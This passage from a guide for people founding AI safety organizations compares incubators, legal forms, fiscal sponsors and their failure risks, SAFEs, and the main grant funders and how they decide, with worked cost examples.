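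The seed network supplied much less than the founders had asked for. In the examples Catalyze published, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 from the network's members, a bit over a third of its target. Coordinal had raised $110,000, and Wiser Human had raised $15,000, less than 4% of its target. These were early figures for organizations that Catalyze had chosen to highlight, so the typical result was probably lower. Small sums can still matter, and Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, had more than a year of runway within three months of finishing the incubator.

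Catalyze's view of what the field lacks also changed. In its original proposal, the problem was too few jobs for capable researchers. By autumn 2025, when it was hiring staff to expand, Catalyze wrote that funding existed and that the bottleneck was a shortage of talented founders. It planned several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap, and preferred new staff to work from the San Francisco Bay Area. The London pilot is therefore no longer a reliable guide to when or where the next program will run, and applicants should check both.

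### Other programs

Incubators and similar programs differ mainly in how much a founder must have decided before applying. A two-week co-founding sprint, which AI Safety Founders began in San Francisco on December 3, 2026, takes founders at the earliest stage. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026), written by one of the organizers, describes how the team designed it. When the team heard that it had funding, it had no program yet but decided to launch a week later. Announcements on every available channel brought five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Emails to carefully chosen people worked much better, and the sprint filled its 30 places and turned away some strong candidates.

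keesbrinkmans was surprised that recruiting and vetting participants was the hardest part. Hundreds of people apply for one job in the field, but most of them want to be hired, and they don't necessarily follow announcements about founding or feel ready for it. Other programs also actively search for founders. BlueDot pays $2,000 for each referred person it accepts, and Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* announces talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals.

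GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, employs people for a year while they work out what to found, and its partners provide $150,000 in seed funding (*Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026). Because the program pays a salary, it is one of the few routes open to somebody with a family and no savings. For people who want to work on European policy, Talos Network is testing an incubation track within its existing fellowship and plans a separate cohort in February 2027.

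Other programs favor companies. Seldon Lab is an accelerator, a program that helps young companies grow quickly, for startups in AI security and assurance. Six teams presented their work at the end of its second batch in April 2026, including Luthien, from the Catalyze pilot. Seldon invests in the companies it accepts, normally in exchange for a share of ownership. Surplus is a three-month incubator for software startups, organized by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and Mox, a San Francisco workspace. Its organizers warn committed nonprofits that they will try to talk them out of being nonprofits. They argue that founders with paying customers learn quickly whether they are producing anything of value.

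Some general startup programs also accept people working on AI safety. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* describes an AI track within 5050, a program that helps scientists and engineers become founders and has helped launch 78 companies. Entrepreneur First's def/acc program backs many kinds of defensive technology, so only some of its companies address catastrophic risks from AI. The companies it has supported include TamperSec.

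Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit with its own venture fund, helps founders without running a standard course. According to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, its staff mentor MATS fellows on founding projects in areas such as cyber defense and recruiting for AI safety. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory of support for founders, lists Catalyze alongside venture funds that back startups working on safe AI.

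The Founders Residency at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organizations, suits people who have already decided what to build. It runs from January 11 to July 2, 2027, for three to six teams. Founders get desks for up to four people, an adviser who knows their organization, and introductions to funders, researchers and possible employees. Constellation provides no money and takes no equity. It expects most teams to arrive with funding but doesn't require it, and it accepts solo founders on the same terms as teams.

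Applicants to Constellation's residency must have tested their plan with people who know the area and explain how six months in the building would change what they can do. Constellation sends people who are still exploring ideas to a fellowship instead. The residency has no curriculum. Constellation reviews each organization's progress around the fourth month and expects most teams to move into their own space at the end.

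| Program | Whom it suits | Place and length | Money and equity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Founders sprint | People looking for a co-founder | San Francisco, two weeks | No grants mentioned | Under way |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Pairs testing each other, with or without an idea | San Francisco, five days | Expenses, and grants of up to $200,000 | Next round not announced |
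| Catalyze Impact | People with a plan or willing to join one | Pilot: online, then London | Stipend on request, donor introductions | Several programs a year planned from 2026 |
| GovAI | People who want a salary while they choose a project | One year | Salary and $150,000 | Reviewing applicants as they come, as of July |
| Talos Network | Founders in European AI policy | Europe | Funding, amount not stated | Separate cohort planned for February 2027 |
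| Seldon Lab | AI security and assurance companies | San Francisco, about four months | Invests in its companies | Second batch finished in April |
| Surplus, from Manifund and Mox | Software startups, preferably for-profit | San Francisco, three months | Seed funding | Latest announced round began in late July |
| Constellation | Founders with a tested plan | Berkeley, six months | Neither | Applications closed on November 15 |

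The two friends with the sabotage tests don't need help finding a partner, but they haven't yet shown that anyone wants the tests. BlueDot's five-day program would suit them if it announces another round. Seldon would make sense only if labs were willing to pay for the tests. Constellation would be a poor choice now but a good one once they have a plan that has survived criticism and want to hire.

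Joining a program also has drawbacks. Most of these programs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and founders from other countries may need a visa. Constellation can probably sponsor visas for a few of them. Founders who sell part of a company for a little early money may regret it if they could have gotten a grant instead. The larger drawback is usually the time a program takes, because three months is a sixth of an 18-month runway.

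### Does incubation help?

Catalyze reported that at the end of its pilot's online phase, 66% of the founders taking part rated their time there at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. After the London phase, 85% did. On average, participants estimated that the program, which lasted about three months, had moved them forward by 11 months.

These opinions are probably sincere, but they are poor evidence that the program had an effect. Participants can't observe how quickly they would have founded an organization without it. They also had reason to be generous to people who were still introducing them to donors. The increase from 66% to 85% means little, because only people who passed the selection in between could answer the second time.

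Other programs use money raised, which seems a more objective measure. BlueDot's 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from other funders, and the companies in Seldon's first batch have also raised more than $10 million. But incubators look for people who are likely to succeed, and such people would raise some money without an incubator.

Suppose that 200 people apply to an incubator and that 20 of them would start a funded organization within a year without any help. If the incubator admits 11 people, including five or six of those 20, about half of its founders will start a funded organization even if the program is useless. The rate among all applicants would be 10%, and the whole difference would come from selection.

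The example is invented, but incubators are normally very selective. Alexandra Bos, who started Catalyze, had earlier reached roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship, an established incubator for charities. People who get that far tend to be capable before the program starts. Charity Entrepreneurship advertises that many of its organizations may be as much as 20 to 60 times as cost-effective as the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Those figures describe the upper end, and an incubator's average can be far below its best results.

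Several programs can also take credit for the same organization. Luthien's founder graduated from MATS before joining the Catalyze pilot and, later, Seldon's second batch. TamperSec's founder was working on the company full-time by September 2024, before the Catalyze program began, and had support from three other funders and programs. Each supporter may have helped, but adding up their success stories counts the same organization several times. Ryan Kidd, who gave Catalyze an early grant, acknowledged a related conflict of interest, because funders might judge MATS partly by what its alumni go on to found.

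When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked in a comment what difference Seldon Lab's first batch had made, Esben Kran of Seldon Lab claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment. That is less than 6% of the $10 million that the companies raised. Kran also credited the program with the success of one company's funding round, which would make the share larger, and with blocking an investor who might have endangered a company's mission. Kran said the program had less influence on the companies' strategies because their founders had strong opinions that were usually good.

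Kran's answer is more informative than the total because it lists specific events and separates them from what the companies did themselves, but it comes from the person whose program is being assessed. The companies could confirm or correct it, and Kran noted that one had independently reported the help it received with its funding round.

A better test would compare the founders an incubator admits with applicants it almost admitted. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a later difference between them would more likely come from the program. An incubator with more good applicants than places could choose randomly among the borderline ones. The organizers of the AI Safety Founders sprint turned away people they considered excellent, so they could follow those people for a year and see how many found co-founders anyway.

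Small groups make such comparisons uncertain. Suppose six of eleven incubated teams are still operating after two years, compared with three of eleven that narrowly missed a place. Even if the program had made no difference and nine of the 22 teams were bound to survive, chance alone would put six or more of the survivors in the incubated group about 19% of the time. Several incubators would have to pool their results over several years before anyone could be confident.

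Until then, founders have to judge a program by whether it offers something they lack and can't easily get elsewhere. A co-founder, a year's salary or a first grant is easy to check for. General advice and a larger network are harder to value, because someone who has finished a fellowship already has some of both. Before accepting a place, applicants can ask past participants what they would have done without the program and whether they still work with the co-founder they met there. These should include people who left early and don't appear on the program's website.

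## Choosing a legal form and a fiscal sponsor

The two friends with the sabotage tests can write code on weekends without a legal form. They need one when a funder offers money, because somebody has to receive it, sign contracts, pay salaries and own the code. They can take grants as individuals, become a project of an established charity, register their own charity, or start a company. The table describes these options under US law, which also affects many founders elsewhere because the field's largest funder is American.

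| Form | Who employs the staff | Who owns the work | Who may give money | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to individuals | Nobody; each person works for themselves | The people who made it | Funders willing to pay individuals | None |
| Sponsored project | Usually the sponsor | Usually the sponsor, unless the agreement differs | Anyone who gives to charities | A few weeks |
| Own charity | The charity | The charity | Anyone who gives to charities | Weeks to incorporate, then often months for tax-exempt status |
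| Company | The company | The company | Investors, customers and a few grantmakers | Days |

### Grants to individuals

An individual grant is the fastest way to start. Coefficient Giving offers pre-seed funding (smaller sums to test an idea) to people who haven't set up a legal entity. The Long-Term Future Fund also makes small grants to independent researchers and new projects, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

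Individuals have little protection, though. The grant usually counts as taxable income. If one friend hires an assistant, that friend becomes the employer, and if somebody sues over leaked data, the friends' own savings are at risk. The friends normally co-own any code they write together. Under US copyright law, either co-owner can let others use it without the other's permission, so a friend who leaves for a frontier lab could let the lab use the tests. A short written agreement at the start can prevent this.

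Many donors won't fund individuals. Ashgro, a charity that houses AI safety projects, says in its *FAQs* that some grantmakers, most commonly private foundations and donor-advised funds, give only to public charities. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. Simani (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* that a quarter of individual giving in the US goes through these funds.

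### How sponsorship works

A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives grants and handles legal and administrative duties for a project without charitable status of its own. Some sponsors absorb the project, which becomes one of their own programs. Lawyers call this Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship. For the two friends, it would work like this:

1. The friends send a sponsor a short description of the work, the likely funder and a start date. If the work fits the sponsor's charitable purpose, both sides sign an agreement about the fee, spending decisions, ownership and how the project can leave. A sample agreement from The Pittsburgh Foundation runs for 24 months and then renews for a year at a time.
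2. The funder signs its grant agreement with the sponsor and pays the sponsor, which records the money on a budget line for the project.
3. The sponsor deducts its fee, either when the money arrives or as the project spends it.
4. The sponsor hires the friends, runs payroll, buys insurance and signs contracts, such as one for cloud computing. The friends direct the work and follow the sponsor's rules on spending.
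5. The sponsor keeps the accounts and files the tax return. The friends supply receipts and write up what they have done for the funder.
6. If the project outgrows the arrangement, the friends set up their own organization, and the sponsor transfers the remaining money and other assets to it.

Apollo Research and Epoch both went through these steps with Rethink Priorities, a research organization whose Special Projects team supports new groups. In a testimonial that Rethink Priorities published, Apollo's chief operating officer said the team helped Apollo launch much faster.

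Moving a project from its fiscal sponsor to a new organization takes planning. Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) explains that the sponsor transfers the money as a new grant, so the new organization must be able to use charitable money for the same purpose. Some funders must consent before unspent money moves, and every contract must be reassigned or ended.

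Other sponsors only pass funding on, an arrangement called Model C. The project is a separate person or entity. The sponsor's board approves the project before fundraising begins, and the sponsor then receives the donations and makes a grant to the project under a written agreement. The project employs its own staff, bears its own legal risks and normally keeps what it creates. According to Raft Foundation, which offers both models, these grants generally count as taxable income, although many projects can offset this by deducting their expenses. Model C suits founders who already have an entity and need a charity only to receive the money.

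Founders often misunderstand who owns the money. In Model A it belongs to the sponsor, even when the budget line has the project's name on it. In Model C it belongs to the sponsor until the sponsor makes the grant. This is because US tax rules require a charity that funds people without charitable status to keep control of the money and check how they spend it. According to Nonprofit Brief, a budget line alone doesn't oblige the sponsor to spend the money on that project; the obligation comes from promises made to donors. The friends should ask the funder to name the project's purpose in the grant agreement, and ask the sponsor to commit in writing to holding the money for that purpose.

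Under the terms in Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), the sponsor owns whatever an absorbed project creates unless a written agreement provides otherwise. Before signing, founders should agree with the sponsor on whether the code, name and website go with them when they leave, and the agreement should include a separate clause for the code.

### Sponsors that serve AI safety projects

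Several sponsors know the field well enough to understand why someone would want to test a model for sabotage. Ashgro takes only AI safety projects and absorbs them as described above. Its examples of a good fit are an independent researcher with a grant and a new five-person policy group. Convergence Analysis, in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, offers to host a few outside teams alongside its own research. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) specializes in university groups but also sponsors independent projects. It has supported more than 150 groups and projects since 2017 and spent more than $33 million on its programs.

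| Sponsor | Fee | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Usually 5–10% of the project's income | AI safety only; accepts projects from most countries |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | At least $100,000 of spending a year; start within six months; answer within two weeks of a first call |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically 14% or more | Also runs hiring rounds and events and helps with US and UK visas |
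| BERI | Free for the university groups it chose in its 2023 call | Buys equipment and hires help that universities make hard to get |

Other sponsors include Beacon, which serves researchers working on catastrophic risks, and Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor with more than 600 projects. *Founder Toolkit* also lists SparkWell, a temporary home for nonprofit projects that intend to become independent. A commenter on *Announcing SparkWell* explained that founders who have already decided to set up their own entity can hire Impact Ops instead.

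Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship by the end of 2025 and supported 15 projects. Some of the others probably found another sponsor or never got a grant. Convergence Analysis tells applicants that it often refuses projects because its own capacity is limited. Founders should contact two or three sponsors while waiting for a funder's decision.

A sponsor's charitable status also limits what a project can do. Ashgro can't support a candidate for office and can spend only a limited amount on influencing legislation. It could sponsor a group that plans to publish neutral research on AI policy, but not one that mainly wants to lobby for a bill. A group would face the same restrictions if it registered its own charity.

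### The fee on a $300,000 grant

On a $300,000 grant, Ashgro would usually charge between $15,000 and $30,000. Convergence Analysis bases its fee on spending, so if the fee comes out of the same grant, the project would pay about $19,600 and have about $280,400 to spend. Rethink Priorities would charge 14% of the grant, or $42,000.

Founders can instead run their own charity. They first incorporate a nonprofit in their state and appoint a board, then apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, for charity status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Commenters on *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide to sponsorship, noted that a charity expecting to receive no more than $50,000 a year can use a short form. A charity with a $300,000 grant has to use the long form. The commenters also noted that if a charity applies within 27 months of its founding, approval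 is backdated to the founding date.

This rough estimate assumes that two people spend the whole grant in their first year. The costs of running a charity are guesses, which founders should replace with real quotes.

| First-year cost | Own charity | Sponsor charging 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | $21,000 |
| Lawyer, incorporation and IRS application | $5,000 | $0 |
| Bookkeeping, payroll and tax return | $14,000 | In the fee |
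| Insurance and state registrations | $6,000 | In the fee |
| Founders' time, at $60 an hour | $15,000 (250 hours) | $4,500 (75 hours) |
| Total | $40,000 | $25,500 |

The sponsor saves the friends $14,500, mostly in the value of their time. At 14% the sponsor would cost a total of $46,500, which is more than the charity, though a founder who needs a visa may be willing to pay the difference. On these estimates, a sponsor charging 7% is cheaper than a charity until the project's income reaches about $500,000 a year, and one charging 14% is cheaper until about $250,000. The true thresholds are higher, because a charity's costs also rise as it grows.

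The comparison leaves out the time spent waiting for the IRS. Two people who can't use their grant until the IRS replies may lose much of the exploration period that Coefficient Giving envisions. For most new groups, a sponsor's speed matters more than a few percentage points on the fee.

*How to accelerate your new EA organization* similarly concludes that fiscal sponsorship helps new and small groups most. Its writer disclosed working for the Rethink Priorities team that sells this service.

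### When a sponsor fails

The most common complaint about sponsors is that they are slow. A lawsuit against one project can hurt every other project in the same charity, so sponsors tend to be cautious about spending, hiring and travel. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* promises founders that they will keep decision-making authority, while the sponsor provides oversight. But Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that sponsors differ in how much control they keep. The best people to ask about a sponsor are the leaders of its current projects, who know how many days it takes to pay an invoice.

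Some disputes are much more serious. KQED reported that Artist As First Responder, an arts project in Oakland, had accused its sponsor of misusing its budget. The project's staff had gone without pay since August and without health insurance since September.

The best-documented recent collapse of a fiscal sponsor is that of the Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia, which sponsored about 50 community groups. Its revenue grew from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank* (2025), the federation let some groups spend money they didn't have and covered the gap with other groups' money. One group, Lil' Filmmakers, was supposed to have $170,000. In March 2025 the federation failed to pay that group's rent on time, and in August it missed payroll. A new chief executive froze outgoing payments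 to find out how much each group should have, and the sponsorship program closed on December 31.

Twenty-four active groups lost $426,081, an average of almost $18,000 each, according to a financial review described in WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*. The groups' own campaign puts the losses at $719,812 across 62 organizations. Ones Up, a career program for young people with a budget of roughly $800,000, closed permanently.

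Lil' Filmmakers had received monthly accounts from its sponsor for years and seen no major problem in them, but a balance on a statement doesn't prove that the cash exists. Before signing, founders should ask for the sponsor's latest audit. They should also ask whether the sponsor lets any project overspend and whether its cash at least equals the total it owes to all its projects. They can limit their losses in a collapse by asking the funder to pay in installments. If the friends receive their $300,000 in four quarterly payments and spend each before the next arrives, a collapse would cost them at most $75,000. Five months passed between the missed rent and the missed payroll, so founders should call the sponsor's other projects the first time a payment is late.

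Such failures seem to be rare. *Setting the record straight* (Lara and Hoffman, 2026) counts 415 sponsors with more than 20,000 projects in the US and Canada, though both writers run sponsors. An accounting professor told the Inquirer that sponsors get into financial trouble much less often than other nonprofits. But when a sponsor fails, all its projects can suffer at once. The collapse of the International Humanities Center, which had more than 200 projects, cost them an estimated $1 million or more, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Global Nonprofit Ponzi Scheme*.

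Even an orderly closure by a sponsor can disrupt its projects. The board of Open Collective Foundation (2024) announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve the charity. Mike Strode's *Important update* (2024) gave the charity's projects until March 15 to stop taking donations, until June 30 to stop employing people and until September 30 to spend or move their money. A project with staff therefore had about four months to find them a new employer. Rethink Charity sponsored projects in effective altruism, a movement that many AI safety funders come from. It ended its program in 2022 because it thought other sponsors could do the job as well. Founders should ask for a notice period of at least six months.

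Even a solvent sponsor can lose access to donors. Simani found that the largest donor-advised funds cut off charities with little or no explanation. If a fund stops giving to a sponsor because of one controversial project, the sponsor's other projects lose that money too.

US rules on fiscal sponsorship may soon become stricter. The tax code doesn't define the term, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of HR 9721* (2026), but a Treasury lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* expects the IRS to define it for the first time. In July 2026 a House committee voted 23–15 for a bill that would make sponsors report their projects to the IRS. To justify the bill, the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026) cites a charity that sponsored a group the Treasury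 later called a sham charity raising money for terrorists.

The bill would also tax sponsors that fail to control their projects properly. Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) reports that nonprofit leaders want Congress to withdraw and rewrite it. The bill would apply to tax years beginning after 2027, according to PwC's *Tax exempt org transparency and foreign influence bills advanced*. If it passes, sponsors will probably ask for more paperwork and give projects less freedom.

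### Charity or company

A charity has no owners. Its board controls it and can dismiss the founders, and nobody can take a share of its profits. It can still charge for its work, so the friends could register a charity and sell their tests to labs at a fair price, provided the sales serve its charitable purpose. But it can't sell shares, so a group that needs $10 million for computers before it has customers may have to form a company to raise the money from investors.

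An ordinary company is hard to fund with grants because the money would help enrich its owners. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose, like making AI systems easier to audit. In Delaware, where many US startups incorporate, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

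The commitment is weaker than it sounds. Directors decide how to strike the balance, and in Delaware only shareholders who own a certain minimum can sue to enforce it. Shareholders can also vote to remove the purpose from the charter. The strength of the commitment therefore depends largely on who owns the shares. A funder that wants a stronger guarantee can write conditions into its grant, such as requiring the company to publish the results the grant pays for.

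Turning a company into a charity is easier than the reverse, because a company's owners can give its code to a charity, but a charity has to keep its assets in charitable use. If the friends build their tests inside a sponsor and then start a company, the company would normally have to pay the sponsor a fair price for any code it takes over. Founders who expect to sell software should raise this with the sponsor before writing the code.

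### Simple agreements for future equity

New companies often raise their first money through a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), which the startup accelerator Y Combinator introduced in 2013. An investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company first sells shares at an agreed price. The investor and the founders don't have to decide what the company is worth today, which is difficult when it has just started. Unlike a loan, a SAFE has no interest and no repayment date.

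Most SAFEs include a valuation cap, which is the highest company value at which the investment can turn into shares. In the version now in common use, the cap includes the money raised through SAFEs. An investor who puts in $500,000 with a cap of $5 million therefore gets at least 10% of the company ($500,000 ÷ $5,000,000) just before the next investors arrive. At 10%, each friend's share falls from 50% to 45%. If new investors then buy 20%, everyone else's share shrinks by a fifth, leaving the SAFE investor with 8% and each friend with 36%. If the new investors value the company below the cap, the SAFE investor gets their lower price and therefore more than 10%.

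SAFEs are quick to sign, so founders can easily sign too many. Three on the same terms would leave the friends with 35% each before any new investor comes in. If the company closes before the SAFEs turn into shares, the SAFE investors get whatever remains after creditors are paid, which is often nothing. Once the SAFEs turn into shares, these investors can usually vote, including on whether to keep the public purpose. Founders should therefore choose them as carefully as they would choose board members.

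### What funders' rules imply

The choice of legal form usually depends on who is likely to fund the organization. For seed funding, a team's first sizeable money to hire and operate, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind expects founders to have a legal entity or a sponsoring charity, or to be ready to arrange one quickly. It doesn't expect to fund companies that aren't public benefit corporations, and it warns that grants to for-profits and people outside the US can take longer. It also offers to introduce promising companies to investors.

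| Likely source of money | Form that fits |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, to test an idea | Individual grant or sponsored project |
| Coefficient Giving, to hire a team | Sponsored project, own charity or public benefit corporation |
| Private foundations and donor-advised funds | Sponsored project or own charity |
| Venture investors | Company |
| Frontier labs that buy tests | Company or charity |

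Some funders also look down on sponsored projects or refuse to pay the sponsor's fee. Founders should ask about both before writing a budget, because an unexpected 7% fee on $300,000 is $21,000, more than a month of one person's salary.

The friends don't yet know whether labs want their tests, so they should wait to choose between a charity and a company. If one of them needs a salary soon, a fiscal sponsor can employ both, and the arrangement is cheap to end if the tests have no users by the end of June. If labs are willing to pay, a public benefit corporation becomes attractive, although income from the labs would make it harder for the friends to judge those labs' models in public. If only foundations are interested, the friends can stay with the sponsor until its fee is more than their own bookkeeper would cost.

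## Raising the first grant or investment

The two friends with the sabotage tests have a plan and a choice of legal forms, but no funding yet. Most AI safety organizations depend on grants from a small number of philanthropic funders. Some raise money from governments or investors.

### Who pays

The table gives rough figures for AI safety alone, taken from a public digest of funders dated August 2026. The digest's compiler used published grants, announcements and job advertisements, and warned that many of the numbers were best guesses.

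| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it tends to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Everything from first tests of an idea to large organizations |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Projects it recommends to wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
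| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Reducing the risk of human extinction, including efforts to restrict AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Whatever its participating donors choose |
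| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | $10 million | Urgent gaps |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Small projects, often within days |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million | Individuals and new projects |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | $3 million | Grants of $5,000 to $200,000 |
| Total | $554 million | $1.79 billion | |

The digest has only one yearly figure each for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table repeats each fund's figure in both columns.

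Grant sizes show which funders suit a beginner. In 2025, the average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $26,000 at Manifund. A few very large grants raise Coefficient's average. Still, a pair who need $30,000 for a prototype should probably start with Manifund, BlueDot or the Long-Term Future Fund. A group that needs $3 million has only a handful of funders to approach.

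The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become the third-largest funder this year, but its money is hard for a newcomer to get. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first wave of $40.5 million for 208 community organizations across the United States, none of it related to catastrophic risk. According to the digest, only two people were working on the foundation's AI safety grants.

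Governments also fund AI safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, so at most 7.5% succeeded. The scheme has £27 million in total, an average of £450,000 per project if it spends everything on those 60. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money.

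### One funder's share

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and should supply about 56% in 2026. Its giving should more than double, but giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation should grow faster.

The totals count some money twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons began with tentative promises of about $24 million, including $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, and $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants.

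Double counting hardly changes the result, though. Leaving out BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons raises Coefficient's share in 2026 by only a percentage point. The forecasts for other funders matter much more. The Longview estimate doubles the growth in its published total during the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation had announced only $130 million when the compiler estimated $250 million. If both give half of what the table shows, Coefficient's share would be 67%. Coefficient's 2025 figure also leaves out grants it did not publish.

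Coefficient's judgment may affect grants beyond those funded by the Moskovitz fortune, because its staff also advise other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than double that by late 2025.

Concentrated funding makes a founder's chances with different funders less independent. Suppose three funders would each accept a proposal with a probability of 20%. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one grant is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). If the second and third copy the first, it is 20%. Real funders are somewhere in between, because they talk to one another and read the same references. A founder whom Coefficient has rejected should therefore ask for the reason, since the next funder may ask too, and then look for a funder with different views.

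A first grant is harder to raise when donors wait for others to give first. Lightcone Commons points out that investors want to be early, because early money buys a larger share of a company, while donors would rather be last. If someone else funds a project, donors can spend their own money on things only they care about. A first grant therefore often depends on one person who is willing to give before anyone else does.

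### Program officers

Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic employ staff who investigate proposals. Hazell (2026) described this work in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, after two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. An officer investigates a proposal and writes a recommendation, which senior colleagues approve or reject. Officers can also suggest a larger budget, suggest hiring for a role the founder hadn't considered, or make the second half of the money depend on a milestone.

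Hazell also described active grantmaking, in which a grant officer thinks of an organization the field lacks and then looks for someone to start it. Some founders therefore get money for an idea that came from the funder.

The people who approve a grant know much less about it than the officer does. Hazell thought that grants that seem obvious to a specialist often don't seem so to a busy chief executive. The friends can help by writing a page that the officer could pass on almost unchanged. It should explain in plain language what the tests detect, who has asked for them, and what will exist in a year if the grant succeeds.

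There are few grant officers. In March 2026, Hazell guessed, after about 20 minutes of estimating, that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full-time. Dividing the expected total for 2026 among them gives about $30 million to $60 million each. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Hazell wanted more people to become grantmakers and so had reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient's public decision to pause its open call for AI governance projects, partly to free staff for active grantmaking, also suggests a shortage.

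A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an idea is bad. It is still a reason to seek criticism, because a founder who blames every refusal on funders' overworked staff will miss flaws in the plan.

The time it takes to get a grant varies widely. One group that received a very large grant from Coefficient reported that it took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Lightcone Commons says charitable grants in general take more than six months on average, but it gives no source and promotes itself as a faster alternative. A new team should plan for six months.

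### Regrantors and small rounds

Some funders give individuals, called regrantors, a budget to grant as they see fit. A regrantor who knows the founders can decide in days because nobody else has to agree. Manifund arranges grants this way and publicly lists each proposal with the amount it has raised.

Small rounds with named judges are nearly as quick. Manifund's *grantmaking ai* page describes a $1 million round in July 2026 that offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project to people without a legal entity. The organizers promised decisions 15 days after the deadline. The three reviewers were Ryan Kidd of MATS, the researcher Gavin Leech, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has donated more than $1.5 million. Leech asked for evals, critiques and strange ideas that might turn out well.

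The Long-Term Future Fund was once the usual first place to apply. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.2 million in 327 grants, an average of $37,000. It accepted 37% of applications, with a median response time of 29 days. The fund is now reorganizing and may be slow to pay, so those figures are a poor guide for planning.

Regrantors fund people they have heard of, so two unknown researchers have to become known first. They could, for example, publish three of their tests and send them to a regrantor who has backed similar work.

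### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both use a method called the S-process, which lets donors with different opinions share the cost of grants. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in summer 2026, works like this:

1. Applicants submit a proposal that every participating donor and evaluator can read.
2. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order in which they would fund them, and notes how much money each should get before the next one becomes the better choice.
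3. Donors rank projects in the same way, or rank the evaluators they trust and let them choose.
4. Software combines the rankings. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.
5. Donors approve their final lists and undertake to pay within two months.

Suppose one donor has $9 million to give and wants the sabotage tests to receive up to $100,000. Another has $3 million and wants them to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first donor pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second donor covers the remaining $50,000 alone. The tests get $150,000, and each donor has paid $75,000.

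Nobody can veto a project in the S-process. A strange proposal that five evaluators dislike can get funded if a sixth ranks it near the top and donors trust that person with enough money. A program officer who proposes a grant, by contrast, has to overcome the doubts of several colleagues. The S-process therefore suits founders whose idea divides opinion. But evaluators read and discuss one another's notes, which may make their opinions more alike over time.

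Applying to Lightcone Commons is easy. *Apply for funding* asks what the applicant is working on, how they would use the money, who is involved, and some practical details. Individuals, charities and companies can apply, and the platform offers fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable. It warns that it probably can't pay people in Russia or India. An Indian researcher suggested a contract for paid research instead of a grant, and Habryka promised to look into it.

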